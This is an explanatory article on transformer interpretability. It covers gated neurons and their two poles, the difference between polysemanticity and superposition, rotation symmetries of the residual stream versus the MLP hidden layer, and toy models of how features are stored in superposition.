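# Distributed and neuron-aligned features in transformers: how they compute and how well they can be interpreted

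## Neurons, directions and superposition in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training sets billions of numerical weights, but nobody specifies what each one is for. Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards which properties of a text the network detects, where inside the network those properties are represented, and how later steps use them. They have long disagreed about the right unit of study. A network might use a single neuron to record that a text is in French, or it might spread that record over hundreds of neurons that each take part in many other records.

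It would be far more convenient if each neuron represented one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Early studies of neural networks found many neurons that closely matched recognisable concepts, as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Later studies reported neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, and much of the field moved from studying neurons to studying directions that a second network learns. In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Their argument depends on details of how modern neurons work.

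### The residual stream and the gated neuron

A transformer carries a vector for each token from its first layer to its last. This vector, called the residual stream, typically contains thousands of numbers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is a running sum of the earlier layers' outputs. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for each possible next token.

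Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. In the models that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the MLP layers hold about two thirds of all parameters.

An MLP layer consists of thousands of parallel neurons. In the older design, a neuron takes one weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Most recent models use a gated design. According to *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which describes a tool for inspecting gated neurons, the OLMo and Llama models use a variant called SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a close relative.

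A gated neuron takes two weighted sums. Let x be the residual stream at one token, after a normalisation step that rescales it. Neuron i computes a gate projection g_i = w_gate · x and an up projection u_i = w_up · x, each with its own weight vector. Its activation is

a_i = SiLU(g_i) · u_i, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

SiLU is a smoothed ReLU. For large positive z it is nearly z, and for large negative z it is nearly zero. In between it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. The gate therefore roughly determines whether the neuron is on, and the up projection supplies the sign and part of the size of its activation.

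The neuron then adds a_i times its output vector to the residual stream. The output vector is one column of the down projection, the layer's last matrix. It is the same for every input, and only a_i varies. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is one that researchers add to the stream by hand to push a model's behaviour one way.

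### Why a gated neuron has two poles

A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive, so the neuron can add its output vector but never subtract it. A gated neuron can do both, because its activation is SiLU(g) times u, and it subtracts the output vector when this product is negative. For example, if g = 2, SiLU(g) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3 when u = 3 and about −5.3 when u = −3. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calls each sign of the activation a pole, and several of the recent studies treat the two poles as separate units.

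There is a good reason for doing so: the poles respond to different inputs. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(g) is close to g, and the activation is close to the plain product g · u. By school algebra,

g · u = ¼ [(u + g)² − (u − g)²].

When the gate is open, the activation is strongly positive if the residual stream points along w_up + w_gate and strongly negative if it points along w_gate − w_up. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) call these directions, up to sign, the neuron's two effective encoders and report that they are nearly at right angles. Knowing which inputs make the activation strongly positive therefore tells a researcher little about which make it strongly negative. In the layer of Gemma 3 4B that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined most closely, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units turns 10,240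 neurons into 20,480 units.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding the reverse of its output vector. Interpreting that vector without accounting for the sign would therefore get the neuron's effect backwards.

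Even a neuron's positive activations can cover two different cases, because the activation is the product of the SiLU of the gate and the up projection, and two negative factors also give a positive product. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector represents "again". On 67.7% of tokens, the gate was positive and the up projection negative, so the neuron suppressed "again". The strongest of these cases usually came just before another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". On 17.34% of tokens, both projections were negative. SiLU of a slightly negative gate is slightly negative, so the product was positive and the neuron promoted "again", often right after the word "once". When both projections were positive, the activation was also positive, but there was no obvious pattern. This is one hand-picked neuron, but it means that a list of the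 texts with the highest positive activations can mix an interpretable case with an uninterpretable one, or miss the interpretable case altogether.

The choice of positive pole is arbitrary. Flipping the signs of both the up weights and the output vector doesn't change what the neuron does, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

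### Features, directions and privileged axes

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. Gurnee and colleagues define it as an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being written in Python. A broader definition includes any property of the input that the network represents and uses, even if people have no word for it. The broader definition is better for comparing ways of storing features because it doesn't assume that every feature is interpretable.

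The activations of a layer with n neurons form a list of n numbers, which is a point in n-dimensional space. In the standard picture, each feature has a direction in that space, given by a vector v of length 1. A feature present with strength s contributes s · v to the activations. A later part of the network can recover the strength by taking the dot product of the activations with v, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A single neuron also corresponds to a direction, the vector with a 1 in that neuron's place and 0 everywhere else. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* notes that if each feature had its own neuron, the features' directions would all be at right angles to each other.

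This picture is an approximation. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours depending on how much of it was added, whereas under this picture adding more of a direction should produce more of the same feature. Hewitt also built two vectors that each steered for their own task but whose sum steered for an unrelated third task. Because Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects, the results prove that a network can respond to directions in this way, but not how often it does so with the features it learned in training. Hewitt grants that additive steering and linear readouts work well in many cases.

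The nonlinearity distinguishes the neurons from any other set of axes, because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU returns (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the axes along which ReLU is applied. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and Gurnee and colleagues give this as the reason to think that single neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to mean something by themselves.

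The residual stream's coordinates stand out from other directions through it, although in theory they should be no more meaningful, because the stream has no nonlinearity of this kind. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the updates for each dimension separately.

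### Polysemantic, distributed, superposed

Three terms describe departures from the ideal of one neuron per feature, and people often use them as if they were one.

An individual neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to one. Which label applies depends partly on what a researcher counts as a single feature, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. For gated neurons, it also depends on whether the researcher classifies the whole neuron or each pole separately. For example, a gated neuron that responds to French at one pole and baseball at the other can be counted as one polysemantic neuron or as two monosemantic poles.

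A feature is distributed when several or many neurons represent it together. Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers represent the compound "social security" through a combination of neurons, each of which also fires on many other phrases. Python code, by contrast, seemed to have dedicated neurons in the middle layers. A feature can be distributed without any neuron being polysemantic, for instance when two neurons both respond only to French.

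Superposition means that a layer or space as a whole represents more features than it has dimensions. A space cannot have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions, so some of the features must overlap. When a feature is active, it then distorts the values read for the features it overlaps with, which is called interference.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these arrangements to theories of how the brain encodes a stimulus. In local coding, a dedicated neuron represents the stimulus. In sparse coding, a small subset of neurons does, and population coding involves a whole region. Gurnee and colleagues liken superposition to sparse coding.

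A layer of two neurons is enough to show how the terms differ. Each pair of numbers in the table below gives the activations of neuron 1 and neuron 2 when one feature is present at strength 1 and the others are absent. The overlap is the dot product of two features' directions.

| Code | French text | Python code | Baseball | Overlap | Neuron 1 responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-aligned | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | not stored | 0 | French |
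| Rotated | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | not stored | 0 | French and Python, both at its positive pole |
| Superposed | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 for each pair | French at its positive pole, Python and baseball at its negative pole |

In the rotated code, both features are distributed and neuron 1 is polysemantic, but two dimensions are still enough to represent two features without interference. If the text is Python code, the activations are (0.71, −0.71). Their dot product is 1 with the Python direction and 0 with the French direction, and both readings are exactly right. They remain so when both features are present. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees and flipping one sign would recover the neuron-aligned code.

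Rotating the axes can't do that for the superposed code, because three mutually perpendicular directions don't fit in a plane. When the text is French, the readings are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two features. A readout that treats negative values as zero can ignore those errors. But the code works well only if its features rarely occur together. When French and Python do, their activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both features read 0.5 instead of 1.

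Polysemantic neurons are not, by themselves, evidence of superposition, because the rotated code has them without superposition. Lawrence Chan argues this at length in his essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (2024). He quotes a glossary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, according to which superposition among neurons implies polysemanticity but not the other way round. The implication follows from counting. If every feature has to move at least one neuron, and there are more features than neurons, then at least two features must move the same neuron. (If each pole of a neuron counts as a separate unit, the same conclusion follows only when there are more than two features per neuron.) Gurnee and colleagues more loosely call polysemanticity a consequence of superposition.

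Chan's best example of polysemanticity without superposition is a small ReLU network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. The natural method is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. Someone who tested this network by varying one input at a time would find a neuron that fires when either x or y is large, and would probably call it polysemantic, although the problem has only two quantities in it. One could reply that x + y is the real feature, and Chan accepts that this is partly a matter of perspective. Chan adds two more ways that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition: the features may not correspond to directions, or the network may memorise a lookup table without using any meaningful features. Chan still expects superposition to cause a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real language models, and concedes that the essay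 doesn't demonstrate the alternatives in one.

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the best-known examples of superposition were misreadings. The essay describes superposition as the idea that a network with too few neurons combines unrelated things merely because they do not interfere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the MLP neurons. The residual stream and the MLP neurons have different widths and axes, so a finding about one doesn't carry over to the other.

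Researchers who considered superposition normal built tools to undo it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder is a wide, sparse second network that approximates an MLP layer's whole map from input to output. Both replace the model's own neurons with new units, which is useful only if the neurons are the wrong units. For the superposed code, there is an obvious argument that they are, because no choice of axes gives each feature its own neuron. The rotated code is harder to judge because it stores the same two features as the neuron-aligned code, and a later layer can read both features without error. It is unclear whether these two codes differ in what the network does or only in how easily people can read them.

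## When a change of axes leaves the function unchanged

In a transformer's residual stream, the neuron-aligned and rotated codes for French and Python are interchangeable. For any network that uses one code, there is another that uses the other code and gives identical outputs on every text. The codes generally aren't interchangeable in the hidden layer of an MLP, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

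Two networks can be called "equivalent" in at least three senses. In an exact re-parametrisation, an algebraic rule converts one network's weights into the other's and provably leaves the outputs unchanged. Two networks can also give the same outputs on every input even though none of the architecture's general rules converts one into the other. Or they may only have the same average loss, the error that training minimises. Equal loss is a much weaker relation, because two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly can fail on different questions.

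### Rotating the residual stream

Let x be the residual stream at one token, and let R be any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). Its transpose Rᵀ undoes it, so RᵀR is the identity. We want to build a second network whose residual stream is always Rx where the first network's is x.

The construction starts by multiplying every token's initial vector by R. The next step concerns the matrices that take the stream as input: the gate and up projections, the query, key and value matrices of attention, and the final matrix that scores the next token. Each such reading matrix W becomes WRᵀ, and its result stays the same:

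(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx.

The down projection and the output matrix of attention write to the stream. Each such matrix W becomes RW, so a layer that used to add z to the stream now adds Rz. Since Rx + Rz = R(x + z), the stream after the layer is still a rotated copy of the original. The same argument applies to every later layer, and the final matrix gives the original scores. All the layers share one stream, so every matrix that touches it has to change together, as *ARO* (2026) points out.

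This works only if the normalisation before each layer gives the same result whether we rotate before or after it. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent models, divides x by the root mean square of its entries. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so RMSNorm(Rx) = R · RMSNorm(x). Most models then multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, which does depend on the axes, but we can fold those scales into the reading matrices first. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal and so breaks the symmetry. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved the rotation theorem for RMSNorm and showed how to convert a LayerNorm model to RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the preceding matrices.

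Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if the learned scales stay where they are, and no two coordinates have the same scales in every layer, the only orthogonal changes that leave the function unchanged are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. The condition on the scales held in all five public models Sweeney checked. Sweeney also applied random changes of the permitted kind to seven models, and no output score moved by more than about 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, shifted the scores by 105.8.

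Engineers have used the full rotation since 2024. SliceGPT rotates the stream so that some coordinates carry little information, which leaves the model's function unchanged. It then deletes those coordinates, so the result only approximates the original model. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks.

Whether a feature lies along a single coordinate of the stream does not affect what the network computes. Suppose French lies along (1, 0) in the stream and a neuron detects it with gate weights (1, 0). After the change of axes, French lies along (0.71, 0.71) and the gate weights are also (0.71, 0.71), so the dot product is still 1. A feature's alignment with a coordinate may still reflect how training went, since the optimiser Adam can favour particular coordinates.

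Sweeney proves that rotating the stream also leaves the activations of MLP neurons exactly the same, in both plain and gated layers. A neuron's output vector rotates with the stream, but so does the final matrix, so the neuron still promotes the same tokens. Rotating the stream therefore can't make a polysemantic neuron monosemantic, or the reverse.

### Why the hidden layer is different

A ReLU layer computes W_down · ReLU(W_in · x). To rotate its hidden layer in the same way, we would replace W_in with R · W_in and W_down with W_down · Rᵀ. The two rotations now have ReLU between them:

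W_down · Rᵀ · ReLU(R · W_in · x).

The rotation and its inverse cancel for every input only if ReLU(Rz) = R · ReLU(z) for every z, which is false. In the earlier example, ReLU turns z = (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate z clockwise by 45 degrees, we get (0, −1.41). ReLU turns this into (0, 0), and rotating back leaves (0, 0), so the first neuron's signal is lost.

Gated neurons have a similar problem. A neuron in the rotated code would have to output a mixture such as (a₁ + a₂)/√2, where a₁ and a₂ are each the product of their own SiLU gate and up projection. A single gated neuron can compute only one such product, and in general the sum of two can't be written as one.

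We can rotate the activations after the nonlinearity without changing the layer's output. If a is the list of activations and R is a rotation, then W_down · a = (W_down · Rᵀ)(R · a) exactly. But R · a has to be computed in a separate step, because the nonlinearity comes between W_in and a and so R can't be merged into W_in. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the rotation "cannot be fully absorbed into weights". Attention's value vectors can be rotated without this extra step. A head only takes weighted sums of them, so a rotation merged into the value matrix can be undone in the output matrix.

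*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses the extra computation to help store activations in 4 bits each. This is hard when a few activations are far larger than the rest, and rotation spreads those large values out. In each MLP layer, the method applies a rotation called a Hadamard transform just before the down projection and builds its inverse into the down projection's weights. For two neurons, the Hadamard transform turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1) into (0.71, −0.71), which is the step from the neuron-aligned code to the rotated code in the earlier table. A model can therefore contain a fully distributed copy of its MLP activations and still compute the same function, apart from the rounding to 4 bits. However, this requires an additional operation, and the neurons still apply their nonlinearities along the original axes.

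The hidden layer does have some exact symmetries, which Sweeney derives. Reordering the neurons changes nothing as long as their weights move with them. For a ReLU neuron, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c, so we can multiply the input weights by c and divide the output vector by c without changing the function. Plain neurons with smoother activation functions such as SiLU generally can't be rescaled this way. In a gated neuron, the up projection is only a multiplying factor, so we can multiply its weights by any nonzero c and divide the output vector by c. Setting c = −1 swaps the two poles.

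| Part of the transformer | Changes that leave the function exactly the same | Do they mix axes? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm scales folded into the weights | Any rotation or reflection | Yes |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm scales left in place | Reordering coordinates, flipping individual signs | No |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm left in place | Reordering coordinates, flipping all signs together | No |
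| ReLU neurons | Reordering, positive rescaling | No |
| Plain SiLU neurons | Reordering | No |
| Gated neurons | Reordering, rescaling the up projection by any non-zero number | No |

The changes to the hidden layer that leave the function unchanged never mix two neurons. The set of texts on which a neuron responds strongly is therefore a fact about how the network computes, although the neuron's scale and which of its poles we call positive are arbitrary. For a coordinate of the residual stream, that set would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, suspect that this difference is why they needed about a hundred times fewer units to account for a behaviour with MLP activations than with the coordinates of the MLP's output.

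### The same outputs or only the same loss

A distributed hidden layer can sometimes compute the same function as a neuron-aligned one, even without a rotation symmetry. Suppose a layer must pass on two numbers, x and y. One network uses four ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), then recovers x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and y in the same way. A second network does the same with p = (x + y)/√2 and q = (x − y)/√2 in place of x and y, then recovers x as (p + q)/√2 and y as (p − q)/√2. Both networks give the same output for every input. Each neuron depends on only one of the two numbers in the first network, but on both in the second. Reordering or rescaling the neurons can't turn one network into the other.

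The trick works because the function is linear, so the bends in the ReLUs cancel. If the layer must output ReLU(x) and ReLU(y) instead, its function bends along the lines x = 0 and y = 0. A ReLU neuron bends only where its own weighted sum is zero, so any network with one hidden ReLU layer needs at least one neuron that depends on x alone and another that depends on y alone. The function therefore determines some of the axes. A more general theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, another common type. As Sweeney recounts, Sussmann proved in 1992 that if such a network has no redundant neurons, its function determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips. A large transformer probably has a lot of redundancy, so its function may not determine its neurons as fully.

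Models that match only in loss can differ much more, since training can reach the same loss with more monosemantic neurons or with fewer. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, studied pairs of transformers trained separately on the same task. They blended the weights of each pair and measured the loss barrier, which is how far the blend's loss rises above a straight line between the two models' own losses. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, plain blending gave a barrier of 1.69. Re-parametrising one model to resemble the other before blending reduced the barrier to 0.45 when they used only permutations, and to 0.00 when they allowed any orthogonal change of the residual stream. For small GPT-2-style language models, the corresponding barriers were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41.

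The re-parametrisation is exact, so the realigned model computes the same function as before. The zero barrier concerns only average loss, so it does not prove that the two trained models computed the same function to begin with. When Theus and colleagues aligned two models by matching their weights, the angles of the required rotation were spread almost evenly around the circle. This suggests that the residual-stream axes of separately trained models are largely unrelated.

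### Are a network's own units special?

Two well-known experiments on image classifiers tested whether single units are easier to interpret than arbitrary directions, and they seem to contradict each other.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared individual units with random directions, which are random weighted mixtures of all the units in a layer. For each unit or direction, they found the images that activated it most strongly, using images the network hadn't trained on. In both a handwritten-digit network and AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. One random direction, for example, responded most strongly to digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the units' own axes are no better than random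 ones for studying what a layer represents. They judged this by eye from example rows of images, without a score or count.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out to measure the difference. They assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, such as colours, materials, objects and scenes, many of them pixel by pixel. For each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, they marked the image regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. For each concept, they then divided the area where the marked and labelled regions overlapped by the total area that either covered. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04.

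They then applied a random rotation to the layer and counted again. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. But the rotation destroyed no information, because the rest of the network can undo it. In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues also retrained the later layers from scratch without first undoing the rotation. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated layer and 51.9% with the original.

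A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, and a unit that detects something outside the 1,197 concepts isn't counted as a detector. But both limitations apply equally before and after the rotation, so they can't easily explain a drop of 80%. Bau and colleagues also report that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

I think the two results are compatible, because they concern different parts of a unit's behaviour.

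Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few images with the highest activations, and they acknowledge that this does not explain behavior on other inputs. Bau and colleagues checked whether strong activations matched a concept across the whole collection. A mixture of units can have top images that look alike and still respond fairly strongly to many other things. For example, Zhou and colleagues found a random mixture whose top images consistently showed heads, but over the full dataset it matched heads less well than a single unit did. Researchers have since used random directions as a baseline for language-model neurons too.

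The rotation in these experiments comes after the nonlinearity, as in QuaRot, so it changes how we describe the layer but not how its units compute. Ordinary training can have a similar effect. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, accuracy was 50.5%, compared with about 50.0% without it, but the number of detectors fell considerably. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how interpretable the units are.

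### The same features in different arrangements

If two networks represent the same features along different axes, comparing them neuron by neuron may make them look more different than they are. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, examined this for networks with superposition. One of their measures, soft matching, finds the best pairing of neurons between two networks and averages the correlations between partners.

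Suppose two networks represent the same features, and those features are uncorrelated and equally variable. If a neuron in one network carries a single feature and its partner in the other carries an equal mixture of n features, including that one, their correlation is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three. Longon and colleagues also prove that the score would return to 1 if a method recovered the original features perfectly from both networks, which requires sufficiently sparse features and well-behaved mixtures.

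They tested this on small networks that had to compress 64 features, each active 10% of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. For each size they trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The two networks did arrange the features differently, since nearly every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5 in how it combined the shared features. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared the autoencoders' units. Soft-matching scores were much higher for these units than for the neurons in the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. They were lower in those with 8, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common.

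Results in full-sized image classifiers were similar but less uniform. Sparse autoencoders raised the soft-matching score in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a deep layer of ResNet50, a convolutional network, but lowered it in a middle layer of ResNet50. Longon and colleagues also used linear regression, which can recombine features, so only the network it predicts from needs to have its features separated. Predicting one network's neurons generally worked better from the other network's autoencoder units than from its neurons. Predicting autoencoder units from autoencoder units mostly worked worse, which they attribute to errors accumulating across two imperfect autoencoders. Replacing neurons with autoencoder units improved predictions of human brain responses to photographs by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer.

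The evidence from the small networks is stronger because their true features are known. In the real classifiers, nobody can check directly that two networks hold the same features in different arrangements, and Longon and colleagues concede that the autoencoders may have built new representations instead of separating existing ones. Even the small networks are not exact re-parametrisations of each other, but they show that training on the same task from different starting points can distribute largely the same features over the neurons in different ways. A low neuron-by-neuron score is therefore weak evidence that two networks represent different things.

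## Storing more features than there are dimensions

A superposed code stores more features than it has dimensions, but the features interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when training produces superposition. The model only has to compress a list of numbers and then restore it, so they could study storage separately from the harder problem of computing with superposed features.

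### The toy model

The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a vector h = Wx with d dimensions, where d is smaller than n. The same matrix, transposed, then restores the list:

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column W_i of the matrix is the direction of feature i. Written out for that feature, the output is

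x'_i = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i).

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference from other features. Training minimises the squared error, weighting each feature's error by an importance that stands for how much the feature would help a real network's predictions.

Without the ReLU, the best solution gives the d most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest, because representing another feature would add more error through interference than it removed. The ReLU can filter out some of this interference. If only feature i is active, at strength 1, then the squared error in an inactive feature j is ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)². This is zero if the overlap W_j · W_i is negative and the bias isn't positive, or if the overlap is small and positive and the bias is negative enough to cancel it. The remaining error comes mostly from inputs with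 several active features, which become rarer as sparsity rises.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. If their directions are 1 and −1, the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The model recovers either feature perfectly when only that one is active, but if both have strength 1, they cancel and both outputs are 0. Suppose each feature is always 0 or 1, is 1 with probability p, and matters equally. Superposition then has an average squared error of 2p². Dropping one feature and always guessing its average has an error of p(1 − p), so superposition is better when p is below 1/3. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of crossover in their model, and they call it a phase change because the best arrangement jumps from one solution to the other instead of changing gradually.

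When the model had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the arrangement it learned depended on how sparse the features were. When the features were always active, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. As sparsity increased, larger models also superposed their less important features first, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions for longer.

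### The pentagon, worked through

Five unit vectors lie in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and are numbered in order around the circle. Neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and non-neighbours by cos 144° = −0.81. A bias of −0.31 is just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours. The table gives the outputs when the active features have strength 1.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
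|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The two neighbours get 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the two remaining features get a negative number, which the ReLU turns into 0. Only the correct feature has a nonzero output, but that output is below its actual strength of 1. Trained models compensate with longer vectors. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a feature with strength 1 has an output of about 1, although the outputs for weaker activations are still too low.

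When features 1 and 3 are both active, each receives 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so both outputs are 0. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so its output after the bias is 0.31, although it is absent from the input. Longer vectors don't recover features 1 and 3, and they raise feature 2's false output to about 0.45.

Like the three-feature code, this one works only if its features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time. Elhage and colleagues got a regular pentagon when they trained on five equally important features that were each active 5% of the time.

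It also matters which features occur together. Features 1 and 2 are neighbours, and when both are active their interference happens to cancel the bias exactly, so both outputs are right. In the trained models, features that always occurred together ended up at right angles where there was room and pointing in similar directions where there wasn't. Features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions. This arrangement limited interference mainly to combinations of features that the training data didn't contain.

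### Adding neurons to the toy model

The toy model applies no nonlinearity to its compressed vector, so the vector's axes can be rotated freely, as in the residual stream. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). This gives the layer a privileged basis. They used ten features of unequal importance and five neurons. At each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 models and examined the one with the lowest loss.

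When features were active at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At activity rates between about 20% and 50%, the three most important features still had their own neurons, while two other neurons shared the next three features. At 4% or less, every neuron was polysemantic, and each of the ten features corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of the five neurons. A privileged basis therefore encourages features to align with neurons, but features that are sparse enough can still be spread across more than one neuron.

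The experiment is seriously limited because restoring a list doesn't require a nonlinearity in the hidden layer, as Elhage and colleagues point out. When they gave the hidden neurons a bias, the model learned a positive one, which moved the neurons into the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged. A task that needs the nonlinearity is a fairer test of where features end up.

### How much room there is

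Only d directions can be at right angles to each other in d dimensions, but far more fit if small overlaps are acceptable. At least exp(dδ²/4) directions fit with no two overlapping by more than δ, a standard result proved by choosing unit vectors at random. For 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is about 28,000 directions. Doubling the dimensions squares that minimum, to about 780 million. But halving the tolerance quadruples the dimensions needed to guarantee the same number of directions.

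An overlap of 0.1 is harmless if only one other feature is active. If 50 are active at strength 1 and all their overlaps have the same sign, the error is 5, which is much larger than the signal. Most combinations are much less harmful. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), typical overlaps in d dimensions shrink in proportion to 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Fifty such overlaps with random signs produce an error of only about 0.11.

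Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions are needed to rule out bad combinations of active features altogether. Suppose at most k of n features are active at once, and a dot product must recover every feature to within an error ε. It is enough to keep every overlap below ε/k, because k such errors add up to less than ε. For a fixed ε, this takes a number of dimensions proportional to k² log n, and they proved that no arrangement can do much better. The number of dimensions therefore doubles when n is squared and quadruples when k is doubled. An unrestricted decoding algorithm needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions, but a neuron can't run one because it only computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinearity. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a nonlinearity to the dot product makes little difference to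 the number of dimensions needed.

Two features can overlap without interfering, as long as the vector used to read each one is perpendicular to the direction of the other. For example, if French lies along (1, 0) and Python along (0.71, 0.71), the reading vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1.41) recover both exactly. This works for every feature at once only when there are at least as many dimensions as features, so some interference remains when a model stores more.

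The exponential count also depends on the number of active features staying fixed as the total grows. If each feature instead has the same fixed chance of being active, storing more features means that more are active at once, on average. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the number of features a model can store then grows only in proportion to its number of dimensions, although by a factor that rises with sparsity.

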